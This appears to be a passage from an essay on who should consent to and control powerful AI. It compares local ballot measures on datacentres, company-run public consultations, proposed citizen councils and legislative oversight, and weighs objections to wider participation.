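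Voters had a more direct say over datacentres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states that would restrict their construction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that voters sided against datacentres in almost all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

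These votes let people refuse something that would affect them, which is much closer to real consent than ranking a chatbot's answers. But the consent covers only local effects. A company that loses a vote can build in another town or country, where people may have no vote. Many refusals together could slow AI development, but they would not determine who controls the AI.

Officials and companies made other decisions without a public vote. Austin describes September's White House agreement as only "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a body to coordinate pre-release safety tests and incident reporting. They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, but Austin points out that, unlike that organisation, the new body would have no federal agency overseeing it.

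CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports an objection from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. He has a commercial interest in these questions because the rules could favour larger rivals, but the public has the same reason to ask them.

| Route | Who takes part | What they may decide | Must developers comply? | What it provides |
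|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exercise, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | No | Information |
| OpenAI's exercise, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which answers they prefer | No | Information and a little influence |
| Abiri's constitution (proposed) | One country's citizens | Whether to accept rules for all powerful models | Yes, in that country | Consent by a majority |
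| Frazier's council (proposed) | 100 Americans | Which constitutions qualify for federal contracts | Only to win contracts | Influence |
| Global assembly (proposed) | People from around the world | How fast AI should advance | Only if companies or governments agree | Information and influence |
| Election to Congress | US voters | Who makes the laws | Only with laws that pass | Influence |
| Local ballot measures | Local voters | Limits on nearby datacentres | Yes, locally | Consent to local effects |

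So far, the public has been able to give advice about how AI behaves and make binding decisions about where datacentres go, but it has not had a vote on limits for whoever controls the most capable systems.

### Whether to build it at all

The newsletter Obsolete argues that consultations ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether anyone should build it. It says a legitimate process for a technology this important would start with that question. Because companies can use or ignore the answers, it calls exercises such as Anthropic's little more than "market research".

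This fairly describes the two constitution exercises. Someone who thinks nobody should build such systems cannot say so by ranking four answers from a chatbot. Taking part does not amount to accepting the company's power, just as Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep, does not agree to the voyage by choosing a meal.

The exercises can still be useful for a narrower purpose. As long as companies are building AI, it is better for them to know that people care about accessibility. The superintelligence bill shows that ordinary politics can raise the larger question.

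Obsolete is too confident in predicting that nobody would vote for a technology designed to replace their labour. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of the Americans worried about job losses, but 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Many might vote for some kinds of AI and against others, or for a pause but not a permanent ban. One country's vote also could not settle the question for people in other countries.

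### Whether legislatures are too slow

Dario Amodei has repeatedly said that he wants democratic oversight of AI. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), quoted in Obsolete, he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". In November he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said his essays constantly argue that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI.

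He is less definite about when this should happen. In a podcast interview in February, he suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this yet because legislation is so slow. In September he told CBS that he favoured "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, and that setting it up would take years. He did not want one government in charge, since it could abuse AI as easily as one company could.

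This last worry is a good reason to limit governments as well as companies, but the timing is harder to defend. Obsolete notes that Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, democratic oversight might begin only after the contest for control is over, when the winner would have much less reason to accept it.

Legislatures are probably too slow to rewrite a model's detailed instructions before every release, but they could pass a short law specifying which uses need independent approval and leave the technical standards to an agency. Frazier's proposal divides the work similarly, since a federal testing centre could reconvene the council if the technology changed. Slowness can even be an advantage once a rule is in place, because it makes the rule harder for a controller to repeal.

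Developers do not always treat legislation as too slow. Anthropic has proposed that governments should be able to block or recall dangerous AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to pass binding safety rules before it adjourned in December (The Standard, *In shift, OpenAI calls for US rules on powerful AI*). The company also endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had lobbied against. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compare the positions of five large developers and find that the companies' proposals vary and lack clear rules. Developers can therefore ask for regulation and still want to decide its content.

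### The case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more people should be involved in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Himmelreich argues that most of these decisions don't need special democratic approval, and that existing institutions already govern many of them. Himmelreich adds that participation takes time and money, which can create new injustices, and that participants may overlook moral problems of their own. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions more democratic.

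Frazier's council shows how much time participation can require. Members would spend three months studying AI and two years serving, which may be impossible for someone who cares for young children or works two jobs. If such people drop out, the council will represent those with time to spare. Paying members and providing childcare would help but make the council more expensive.

Himmelreich's objection is strongest for everyday matters and weaker for AI that could let its controller overpower a state, since nearly everyone accepts that such power needs public authorisation. Existing institutions may also be unable to restrain such a controller, particularly if the controller runs some of them.

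In countries with strong agencies, making those agencies more democratic could be the most practical way to protect people. An agency that inspects AI companies, publishes the reasons for its decisions, and answers to courts and elected representatives might do more for the public than another survey. But an American agency answers to Americans, so a farmer in Malawi would depend on its goodwill or on an international agreement that gives his own government a say.
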